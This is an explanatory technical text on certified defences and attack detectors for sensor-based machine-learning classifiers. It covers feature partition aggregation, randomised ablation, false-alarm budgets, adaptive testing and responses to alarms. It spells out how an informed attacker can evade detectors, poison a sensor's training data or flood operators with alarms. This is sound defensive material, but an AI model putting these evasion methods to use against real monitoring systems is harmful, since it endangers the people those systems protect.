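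FPA instead measures an attack by the number of columns it alters. False ankle readings go only to the ankle submodel, which may learn false patterns or a backdoor. The chest and wrist submodels are the same as they would be without the attack. A sensor that gives false readings during training, use or both can therefore change only one vote. In the largest experiment, on more than three million weather records, 35.1% of the predictions were correct and could tolerate seven bad features. For each of those predictions, an attacker could have altered some 21 million training values without changing the result.

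The other submodels come out the same only if training is repeatable, with fixed random seeds, and no information passes between the sets of columns. Deleting a training record whenever any sensor looks faulty would break the second condition, because the ankle device could influence which records the chest submodel is trained on.

The guarantee also assumes correct labels. All the submodels train on the same labels, so in the worst case a single false label could change every vote. To address this, Hammoudeh and Lowd divide both the training records and the columns among the submodels. Each label then affects only one submodel, and r counts bad features and false labels together. However, each submodel has less training data. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) calculates how many false labels each submodel can withstand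 before its vote changes, and combines these numbers into a guarantee for the whole vote.

### Dividing the features by risk group

A certificate that covers up to two bad sensors is little use if one break-in can compromise three. Suppose 11 sensors vote 8–3, and three of the eight in the majority send their readings through the same gateway. An intruder who controls the gateway can flip those three votes and change the result to 5–6.

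The defender can instead give the three gateway sensors a single submodel, which leaves nine submodels in total. If the merged submodel votes the same way as the three it replaces, the vote is 6 to 3, which tolerates one bad submodel. The certificate now covers one risk group rather than two sensors, but it holds against an intruder on the gateway.

Hammoudeh and Lowd divided the columns of their tabular data at random, which is reasonable when nothing is known about how the columns are related. On MHealth, randomly dividing the 23 channels among 11 submodels would scatter the nine ankle channels across most of the submodels, and an attacker who captured the ankle device could then decide the vote.

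No single way of dividing the channels among submodels can match every risk group, because the groups overlap. The defender can still check each row of the threat record separately, only by recounting the votes as if every submodel that uses any of that row's channels had voted for the strongest rival label. If the winner stays ahead of every rival, the decision is certified against that row. With one submodel per MHealth device, altered software on the ankle device affects one vote. Sound that reaches the motion sensors on all three devices affects all three votes, so the vote gives no guarantee against it.

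*Adversarially Robust Abductive Fusion of Pre-trained Transformer-based Perception Models* (2026) criticises voting as weak against attacks that exploit correlated models. One of its tests attacks two detectors, one for colour images and one for infrared, that were trained on paired scenes and rarely disagreed. The defender should count two detectors as one vote if a single attack can fool both.

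Work on image patches shows how much a defender can gain by knowing what the attacker can reach. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, a defence designed for square patches certified 57.7% of the images against a 5-by-5-pixel square, compared with 41.0% for FPA. For 24-pixel rectangles, the specialised defence certified between 0% and 72.7% of the images, depending on the rectangle's shape, while FPA certified 41.6% for every shape. Similarly, a certificate built around a list of devices can be strong for those devices but give no guarantee against an attacker who reaches some other combination of channels.

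### Three devices

With one submodel for each of the three MHealth devices, a decision tolerates one bad device only if all three submodels agree, so a certified label is correct only if each submodel recognises the activity on its own. The chest model alone recognised only 48% of standing windows, so at most 48% of those windows could have a correct, certified label. With five devices, one honest submodel could be wrong and the resulting 4–1 vote would still tolerate one bad device.

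The votes an operator sees may already include a false one. If all three submodels output "walking" and at most one device is compromised, at least two submodels are unaffected, so the vote would have given the same label without tampering.

A 2–1 vote is harder to interpret because the minority vote may come from a captured device or from a submodel that made a mistake on unaltered data. An attacker who controls the ankle device can vote against the other two in every window. The label is still correct whenever the other two are right, but it has no certificate. The attacker can easily shut down a system that stops working whenever it lacks a certificate.

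A tester can measure the protection in advance by computing certified accuracy, the share of test windows that the classifier labels correctly and that have a certificate of the required size. Accuracy under the best possible attack cannot be lower than this. Accuracy under the worst-case attacks described earlier gives an upper bound, because no valid certificate can cover a window that an attack flips. If the two figures are far apart, either the certificate is too cautious or the attack search is too weak.

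### Randomised ablation

Before FPA, the leading certified defence against sparse attacks was randomised ablation, which Levine and Feizi (2019) introduced in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*. It makes many copies of the input. Each copy keeps k of the d features, chosen at random, and hides the rest. A single model labels every copy, and the method outputs the most common label.

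If an attacker has changed ρ features, some copies will contain none of them, and the model's answers on those copies are the same as without the attack. The share of copies that contain at least one changed feature is

Δ = 1 − C(d − ρ, k) / C(d, k)

where C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k features from d. The attack can lower the winner's share of the copies by at most Δ, so the label is safe if the winner's share minus Δ is above one half.

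For example, suppose each copy keeps 3 of 20 sensors. One bad sensor appears in 15% of the copies, so the decision is guaranteed only if the winner gets more than 65% of the votes. With two bad sensors, the
winner needs more than 78.4%, and with three, more than 90.4%. With four, more than half of the copies contain at least one bad sensor, so no guarantee is possible.

The defender usually has far too many combinations to try, so they estimate the winner's share from a random sample, which makes the guarantee probabilistic. In Hammoudeh and Lowd's comparison, the guarantee had a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing, and certifying one prediction took up to 100,000 copies. If the system has few sensors, the defender can compute the exact share instead. For example, 20 sensors form only 1,140 sets of 3, so the defender can run them all.

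The hidden features need a code that no real reading can produce. Levine and Feizi scale each value s to lie between 0 and 1 and store it as the pair (s, 1 − s), while they store a hidden value as (0, 0). A reading of zero becomes (0, 1), so the model can distinguish it from a hidden value.

Ablation gives no guarantee against a sensor that was bad during training. Its single model learns from all the columns, so a poisoned column may affect the model's answer even on copies of the input that hide that column.

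### How the two methods compare

Hammoudeh and Lowd compared FPA with Jia and colleagues' improved version of ablation on four datasets. The task in Weather is to predict a temperature to within 3 °C, and in Ames a house price to within 15%. For both, FPA takes the median of the submodels' predictions and certifies it as a vote. MNIST contains handwritten digits. In the table, a certificate of 4 means that for at least half of the test inputs, the prediction was correct and no change to four features could make it wrong.

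| Dataset | Features | Accuracy of one ordinary model | FPA: certificate, accuracy | Ablation: certificate, accuracy | FPA faster by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | 128 | 92.6% | 4, 76.1% | 1, 75.2% | 3,134 times |
| Ames | 352 | 88.1% | 3, 65.5% | 1, 67.2% | 1,082 times |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,024 | 95.4% | 13, 62.4% | 10, 64.7% | 743 times |
| MNIST | 784 | 99.6% | 12, 87.2% | 10, 93.1% | 235 times |

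FPA gave larger certificates on all four datasets and also covered attacks on the training data. The image results depend on the run-off. With the plain vote, the certificates were 11 on CIFAR-10 and 9 on MNIST, which is worse than ablation on MNIST.

Part of FPA's lead on Weather and Ames comes from the choice of model. FPA used decision trees there, which suit tabular data, while ablation had to use linear models because hiding features does not work well with trees. With linear models, FPA's certificates fell to 3 on Weather and 2 on Ames, still above ablation's 1.

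Both methods lose a lot of accuracy. On Weather, FPA with its best certificate was 16.5 percentage points less accurate than one ordinary model. More submodels allow a larger gap between the votes, but each has fewer features and makes more mistakes. With 5 submodels, accuracy on Weather was 85.3% and the certificate was 2. With 21, accuracy fell to 76.1% and the certificate rose to 4, but with 51, accuracy was only 55.3% and the certificate was 1. A defender should try several divisions of the features on validation data, because more submodels are not always safer.

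FPA is fast at prediction because it runs each submodel only once, which takes about a tenth of a millisecond per prediction on Weather. On the image datasets, at the settings with the best certificates, it took about ten times as long to train as ablation. Its decision trees trained faster than the ablation models, 18 times faster on Weather and 60 times faster on Ames, even with more submodels than in the table.

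Hammoudeh and Lowd chose Weather and Ames as stand-ins for data that come from several sources, but neither experiment involved captured devices. The certificate of 4 on Weather refers to four of 21 random sets of columns. The experiment does not show how many weather stations or instruments an attacker would have to take over.

### Relations between sensors

Separate submodels cannot use relations between sensors. For example, a blocked water filter causes a large difference between the pressure readings on its two sides, but both pressures also rise and fall with the speed of the pump. A submodel that reads only one of the two gauges can do little better than guess whether the filter is blocked.

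A single model that reads both gauges could be accurate, but anyone who controls one gauge would control the difference between the readings. The plant would need more gauges. With three separate pairs, each read by its own submodel, it could tolerate one bad pair whenever all three submodels agreed.

Hammoudeh and Lowd also let submodels share features, which preserves more of the relations between features. One bad feature can then change several votes, and finding the exact certificate becomes computationally hard in general. Sharing helped most when there were few submodels. With 25 submodels on CIFAR-10, it raised certified accuracy by up to 3.5 percentage points over a random division without sharing, but it sometimes lowered accuracy at the largest certificates.

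Randomised ablation can in principle use relations between sensors, because a copy may happen to keep both gauges. But when each copy keeps 3 of 20 sensors, a particular pair survives in only about one copy in 63. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) demonstrates this problem on hateful memes, where the offence often lies in the combination of a picture and its caption. It examined the approach of *MMCert* (2024), which hides random parts of each type of input. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) lists MMCert as the first certified defence for models with several types of input. On the memes, hiding parts of the picture and the caption independently often destroyed the combination, and the certificates failed.

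The 2026 paper's alternative adds random noise to the picture instead of hiding parts of it. This keeps the combination recognisable, but the certificate covers only a limited change to the picture. *MMCert* has a related limit, because it assumes the attacker changes only a certain number of elements in each input. An attacker who controls a sensor can change all of its readings, and then every copy that keeps even one of them may be wrong.

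*SAGG* (2026) gives a certificate for a change to one source alone, for models that process each source separately and combine the results linearly. The label cannot change while the size of the change is below

margin / (2L)

where the margin is the winner's lead in score over the next label, and L limits how fast the scores can change with that source. With a margin of 0.9 and L = 0.1, the limit is 4.5. If the system accepts standardised readings between −3 and 3, an attacker who controls the ankle accelerometer, with its 1,500 readings per window, can make a change of size up to 6 × √1,500 ≈ 232. A certificate of this kind would cover a captured sensor only if the model barely responded to it.

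### Certified labels can be wrong

A certificate protects the label the system outputs, even if that label is wrong. A classifier that always outputs "walking" would have a perfect certificate for every input. *Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025), a paper on the gap between certificates and security, adds that an input already under attack can also have a certificate.

When all 11 sensors are honest, they vote 8 to 3 for the correct label. If an attacker controls five of the eight sensors that voted for it, the vote becomes 3 to 8, and the formula certifies the wrong label against two bad sensors, just as it certified the correct one. Both certificates are valid, but correcting two of the attacker's five votes would not restore the correct label. An operator can trust a certificate of 2 only by assuming that no more than two sensors are bad, and that assumption has to come from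 the threat record.

Cullen and colleagues also warn that certificates can help an attacker by showing how far an input is from a different label. An intruder who controls one sensor and sees a vote of 6 to 5 can tell that this is a good moment to act. They recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model.

Certificates therefore do not replace detectors, and Xu and Li treat the two as complementary. *EnsembleSHAP* (2026) connects the two for models that, like ablation, vote over random subsets of the features. It scores each feature by its contribution to the winning label. To change that label, an attacker has to change the votes of many subsets, and can only change those that contain an altered feature, so the altered features tend to score highly. The method guarantees that at least a certain number of altered features are among the highest-scoring ones,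 provided the attacker changed no more than a stated number. If every feature came from a different device, a technician would have a short list of devices to inspect, with a guaranteed minimum number of attacked devices on it.

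## Setting alarm thresholds and testing against an informed attacker

A detector gives each window a suspicion score and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. A lower threshold catches more attacks but causes more false alarms. Papers usually report this trade-off in percentages, which make it hard to tell how many alarms someone will have to handle.

### False alarms in a day

*Detection of Sensors Used for Adversarial Examples against Machine Learning Models* gives limits of 6% false alarms and 3% misses for its removal test. A detector at those limits that checks consecutive ten-second windows checks 8,640 windows a day. With no attack, it raises 8,640 × 0.06 ≈ 518 false alarms a day.

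Now suppose an attacker alters ten of those windows. On average the detector flags 9.7 of them, along with about 518 clean ones. The share of alarms that are real is

9.7 / (9.7 + 517.8) ≈ 1.8%

so a technician who investigates every alarm finds nothing 98 times in 100. The cause is the rarity of attacks. If the attacker altered half of the day's windows, 94% of the alarms would be real. A test set with equal numbers of clean and attacked windows therefore makes a detector look far more useful than it would be in service.

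Calling the technician only after three alarms in a row reduces false calls, but by less than it would if windows were independent. With independent windows, the chance of three false alarms in a row would be 0.06³ ≈ 0.02%, or about two a day. But whatever caused one false alarm, such as a heavy bag or a loose strap, is usually still there ten seconds later. Suppose a false alarm in one window makes the chance of another in the next window 80%, while the overall rate stays at 6%. The 518 false alarms a day then fall into about 104 runs, of which about 66 reach three windows, so the technician gets about 66 calls a day instead of two.

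Waiting for three alarms in a row also delays the response until the third window ends, 30 seconds after the attack began. The system never responds to an attack that lasts only one or two windows, and one may be enough to hide a fall. An attacker can also repeatedly alter two windows and leave the next one alone, which produces three alarms in a row only when the untouched window causes a false alarm.

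### Choosing the threshold

Xu and Li recommend that the defender first decide how many false alarms the staff can handle and how much each response may cost, then use validation data to pick a threshold, and only then measure how many attacks still succeed. Choosing the threshold that gives the best score on the test data leaks information from the test into the design.

If a technician can check five false alarms a day, the detector may flag at most 5 of the day's 8,640 clean windows, or 0.058%. When a test of n independent windows produces no false alarms, the true rate could be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. To show that the detector meets the 0.058% limit, the defender therefore needs about 5,200 independent clean windows without a false alarm, which is more than 14 hours of recordings. The one-minute activities of the two MHealth test volunteers provide only 96 non-overlapping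 windows, so even if the detector raised no false alarms on them, it could still raise as many as about 270 a day.

An average can also hide a high alarm rate for one wearer. If the detector flags 60% of one person's windows and none of nine other people's, the average rate is only 6%, but the person getting the alarms will soon stop wearing the device.

Many papers report only the AUROC, which measures how well a detector's scores separate attacked from clean inputs across all thresholds. Two detectors with the same AUROC can catch very different shares of attacks at the permitted false-alarm rate, so a defender should ask for the share caught at that rate.

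### The defeat of ten image detectors

The share of attacks caught also depends on whether the attacker knows about the detector. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, examined ten detectors for images, proposed in seven papers within about a year. Many failed even against an attacker who did not know which defence was in use. Carlini and Wagner then evaded all ten by choosing a loss function for each that optimised the attack to pass the detector as well as fool the classifier. They concluded that adversarial examples need not have the properties that earlier researchers had thought intrinsic to them.

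A linear classifier like the one used earlier shows how this happens. It outputs "running" when 0.9 + 1.2a + 0.5g + 0.2m is above zero, and all three standardised readings start at 0. Suppose a detector flags any accelerometer reading a beyond ±2. An attacker who only tries to lower the score pushes a to its limit of −3, which the detector always flags. But lowering a to −0.8 is enough to change the label, and the detector accepts that reading.

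Sensor studies vary in whether they test defences against informed attackers. The defences of Shahriar and colleagues, Fang and colleagues, and Yang and colleagues were tested against attackers who knew the defence, as described earlier. Kurniawan and colleagues trained their attack against the classifier alone. Two studies from 2025, described below, used only attacks that did not take the detector into account.

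### Running an adaptive test

An adaptive test treats the classifier, the detector and the alarm rule as one system. For a risk group g with mask B_g, the tester searches the permitted changes V_g(x) for the δ that minimises

ℓ(f(x + B_g∘δ), C) + λ · max(0, s(x + B_g∘δ) − τ)

The first term is small when the classifier f outputs the attacker's label C. In the second term, s is the suspicion score and τ is the threshold. This term is zero for any score that raises no alarm, so it does not push the search to lower the score further. The weight λ balances the two terms, and the tester should try several values. An attempt succeeds only if f outputs C and no alarm is raised.

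The procedure is:

1. Take a row of the threat record and fix what the attacker can read and write. Keep every change within the validity rules. Otherwise a detector may score well by rejecting inputs that could never occur.
2. Attack the classifier alone, then the classifier and detector together. If the detector uses random steps, average the gradient over many draws. If it has no useful gradient, attack a substitute or search by trial and error.
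3. If the alarm rule covers several windows, optimise the whole sequence, including which windows to leave alone.
4. Repeat with different levels of knowledge. The attacker might know only the classifier, then also the type of detector, then the threshold, and finally everything, including the response to an alarm.
5. Count the attempts that produced the label without an alarm, as a share of all attempts. Report this for every risk group and every pair of classes that matters, with the worst group beside the average, because an attacker who has the choice will use that group.

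The results in step 4 form a curve. If attacks rarely succeed before the attacker learns the threshold but nearly always succeed afterward, the protection depends on keeping the threshold secret, and an insider or a patient observer could learn it. For an attacker who learns by querying the system, Xu and Li also ask for the attack's success rate as a function of the number of queries.

Success should not fall as the attacker's knowledge or budget grows. If it does, the search needs more steps or better starting points.

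A random split of the data puts near-identical neighbouring windows into both training and test sets, so the defender should instead train on some people, set the threshold on others and test on a third group, and do the same with devices and sites. Ten volunteers could be split into groups of six, two and two, rotated until everyone has been in the test group. The attacks used to tune the detector should differ from those used to test it, and the clean test data should include harmless but unexpected changes, such as a replaced sensor or a new activity. Clean windows that the system declines to label count against its accuracy.

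### Attack detectors for charging stations and clean rooms

Meskini, Alcaraz and colleagues (2025) tested two layers of protection in *Analysis of Transferable Adversarial Evasion Attack Detection in IoT and Industrial ADS*. The first layer was six models that label records as normal or anomalous, and the second was a set of separate detectors that look for attacks on those models.

One dataset described electric-vehicle charging sessions with six features, such as energy consumed, cost and duration. The other came from a testbed that imitates a semiconductor clean room, with 11 features, including temperature, humidity and air quality. The attacker did not know the target models but had their training and test data, and used that data to train a substitute neural network. The attacker then ran four gradient attacks on the substitute, altering the continuous features within their valid ranges,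 and fed the altered records to the target models.

The table gives the percentage of anomalous records that each model still detected under PGD.

| Model | Charging: no attack | ε = 0.31 | ε = 0.91 | Clean room: no attack | ε = 0.31 | ε = 0.91 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | 92.1 | 68.5 | 50.7 | 97.8 | 85.1 | 75.4 |
| LightGBM | 89.2 | 65.6 | 47.9 | 96.3 | 85.1 | 67.9 |
| Random forest | 91.0 | 68.2 | 49.9 | 95.5 | 84.3 | 66.4 |
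| XGBoost | 90.8 | 68.8 | 50.4 | 97.0 | 81.3 | 67.9 |
| Smaller neural network (MLP) | 92.7 | 79.0 | 61.8 | 58.2 | 56.0 | 49.3 |
| Deep neural network | 72.5 | 60.0 | 49.7 | 47.8 | 48.5 | 47.0 |

The first four models are ensembles of decision trees. Attacks barely affected the deep network in the clean room, but it was already missing more than half of the anomalies before it was attacked. The clean-room percentages all match multiples of 1/134, so they are probably based on only 134 anomalies.

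(The paper also reports attack success rates, which do not fit these figures. It defines success as the share of anomalies missed, which for CatBoost on the charging data at ε = 0.91 would be about 49%. Its table says 7.61%.)

Most of the attack detectors did badly on F1, the paper's measure, where a perfect detector scores 1. Isolation forest, which learns what ordinary records look like and flags outliers, scored 0.33 to 0.34 on the charging data and 0.40 to 0.42 on the clean-room data. Methods borrowed from image classification, which smooth or round the input and check whether the model's answer changes, scored at most 0.52 on the charging data. On the clean-room data, they scored from 0 to 0.79, depending on the method and the model it protected.

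Detectors trained on examples of attacks did much better. CatBoost scored 0.93 to 0.95 on the charging data and 0.99 on the clean room data, even against attacks that were not in its training data. A neural network trained the same way scored 0.85 to 0.92 on the charging data and 0.62 to 0.66 on the clean room data.

The CatBoost result is promising, but F1 does not give the false-alarm rate. If half of the test records were attacked and precision and recall were both 0.95, the detector would flag 5% of clean records. At one clean record every ten seconds, that is 432 false alarms a day. The unseen attacks were also similar to the training ones, since all four are gradient-based, and none of them tried to evade the attack detector. The things Meskini and colleagues say they did not test include other kinds of attack and retraining as conditions change.

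In a simulated stream of inputs, the best detectors used only about 2.5% to 3% of the processor and took less than a ten-thousandth of a second, although the neural network had occasional peaks. The paper reports energy use below 4 × 10⁻⁵ kWh, or 144 joules. Using 144 joules in a ten-thousandth of a second would take more than a megawatt, so the time and energy figures must cover different amounts of work. Anyone planning for a battery should measure energy use again on the actual device.

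### Where to run the check

Xu and Li divide the checks among sensors, gateways and servers. A sensor has little memory and power, so it suits range checks and other simple tests. A gateway, such as the phone in the MHealth example, can follow readings over time and compare devices. A server can run reconstruction models, compare sites and study long-term trends, but its results may arrive too late for a system that has to react at once.

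Where the check runs also determines which devices the defender has to trust. The ankle device cannot check itself once an intruder controls its software, because the intruder can make it report a low suspicion score. The phone can compare all three devices, but only if the phone has not been compromised. Scores and logs therefore need the same authentication and timestamps as the readings.

Average running time is a poor guide to capacity because each alarm adds work. Suppose a gateway serves 100 wearers and takes 0.05 seconds to process each wearer's ten-second window, or 5 seconds in every 10. It takes another half a second to examine each flagged window more closely. If six windows are flagged in each ten-second period, the total is 8 seconds and the gateway keeps up. If an attacker gets 20 flagged in each period, the total is 15 seconds, and after a minute the gateway is 30 seconds behind.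 Xu and Li ask for throughput under stress and worst-case delay for this reason. They found that the studies they reviewed seldom report delays on particular hardware, energy use or tests of the response to an alarm.

New firmware, a compressed model or a different filter may shift the scores and undo a good result, so the threshold needs checking after each update. The old version should be kept so that it can be restored quickly. If the detector keeps learning after deployment, records should enter its reference data only after someone has confirmed that they are clean.

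### Responding to an alarm

*PASA* (2024), a paper on a detector that uses predictions and attributions, acknowledges that detecting adversarial examples is as hard as classifying them. It argues that detection is still useful where a system can discard the input or alert a person. How useful an alarm is depends on how the system responds, and an attacker who can cause alarms can trigger that response on purpose.

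Measuring again is usually the easiest response to an alarm. In the earlier example, a second check with the same error rates and independent errors would raise the share of alarms that are real from 1.8% to about 23%. But a repeat measurement by the same device is far from independent. Malware that detects the request can send one true reading, clear the alarm and resume the attack. Repeated requests also drain the battery. The second measurement should come from another risk group where possible, and one normal reading should not be enough to dismiss the alarm.

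Excluding the suspected sensor keeps the service running, with some loss of accuracy. But an attacker can exploit this by making an uncompromised sensor look compromised, as described earlier. The exclusion should therefore have a time limit within which somebody inspects the sensor.

A person reviewing alarms can use knowledge that the system lacks, but has limited time. Reviewing 518 alarms at two minutes each takes more than 17 hours. An attacker can flood the operator with harmless alarms and attack once the operator has started to dismiss them. Grouping alarms by device reduces the operator's work without discarding any alarms. The choice of person also matters, because asking the wearer whether the steps were real is no use if the wearer is faking them.

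When a wrong label could injure someone, the system can fall back to a safe state, such as slowing a pump or returning control to a human. Attackers have the most reason to abuse this response, because they can stop production by triggering a convincing alarm. Xu and Li suggest that an industrial system respond to a suspicious reading with redundant measurement and a safe operating mode before any shutdown, and that a medical monitor seek clinical confirmation. For the most disruptive responses, the defender can require evidence from two risk groups, unless waiting for it would be more dangerous than stopping.

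### Switching to a more resilient model

A slower response is to replace the classifier. In *ReLATE+*, Kocal, Gungor and colleagues (2025) describe a system that detects an attack on a batch of recordings, identifies its general type and chooses a model that withstood similar attacks on similar data. They tested it on six datasets, mostly of human activity.

The detector looks for unusual frequencies with the Fourier transform, which suits patterns that run through a whole recording, and the wavelet transform, which suits brief disturbances. Each method flags a share of the samples in a batch, and the detector uses the higher share. It classes the batch as clean if that share is below 13%, fully attacked if it is above 87%, and partly attacked if it is in between. A second model then classifies the attack as one that follows gradients in steps or one that searches for a small or sparse change.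 Finally, the system finds the most similar stored dataset, takes the three of 14 models that did best on it, trains them on the new data and keeps the best one.

It detected 40 of 42 fully attacked batches and identified the correct group for 88.69% of samples. It also classified one of the six clean datasets as fully attacked, because the Fourier method flagged every sample in it. Two other clean datasets came close to the limit, with 12.22% of their samples flagged. If single windows were flagged at that rate, there would be more than 1,000 false alarms a day.

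Under full attack, the chosen models let through only 1.9 percentage points more attacks than the best of the 14. Even the best model was not always good, though, and on a dataset of arm gestures, 42.9% of attacks still succeeded against the chosen model. The paper reports that the method used 77.68% less computation than training and attacking all 14 models, although the savings it lists for its three cases average 76.67%. Training three models still takes too long for a response to a single window, so the method is better suited to a planned replacement.

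Weak attacks were much harder to detect. When Kocal and colleagues reduced ε from 0.1 to 0.01, the Fourier method's detection rate fell from about 83% to 57%, and the wavelet method's from about 91% to 44%. Kocal and colleagues did not test an attacker who knows the system. Such an attacker could alter one window in twenty, which on three of the six datasets would leave the batch below 13%. The attacker might also imitate a different type of attack, so that the system picks a model that is weak against the real one.

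### Acceptance checklist

Before a detector goes into service, the defender should be able to answer yes to each of these:

- Does the threat record cover every risk group, and does each one have a test?
- Did the staff set a daily limit on false alarms before anyone chose the threshold?
- Does the detector meet that limit on people, devices and sites that played no part in its design?
- Did the tester attack the classifier, detector and alarm rule together, within the validity rules and at several levels of knowledge?
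- Does the report give the success rate that remains for the worst risk group and the most dangerous pair of classes?
- Does the system keep up during a flood of alarms, on the hardware that will run it?
- Does each response have a person in charge and a time limit, and has someone tried to abuse it?
- Is there a list of changes, such as new firmware, a retrained model or a replaced sensor, that require a new test?
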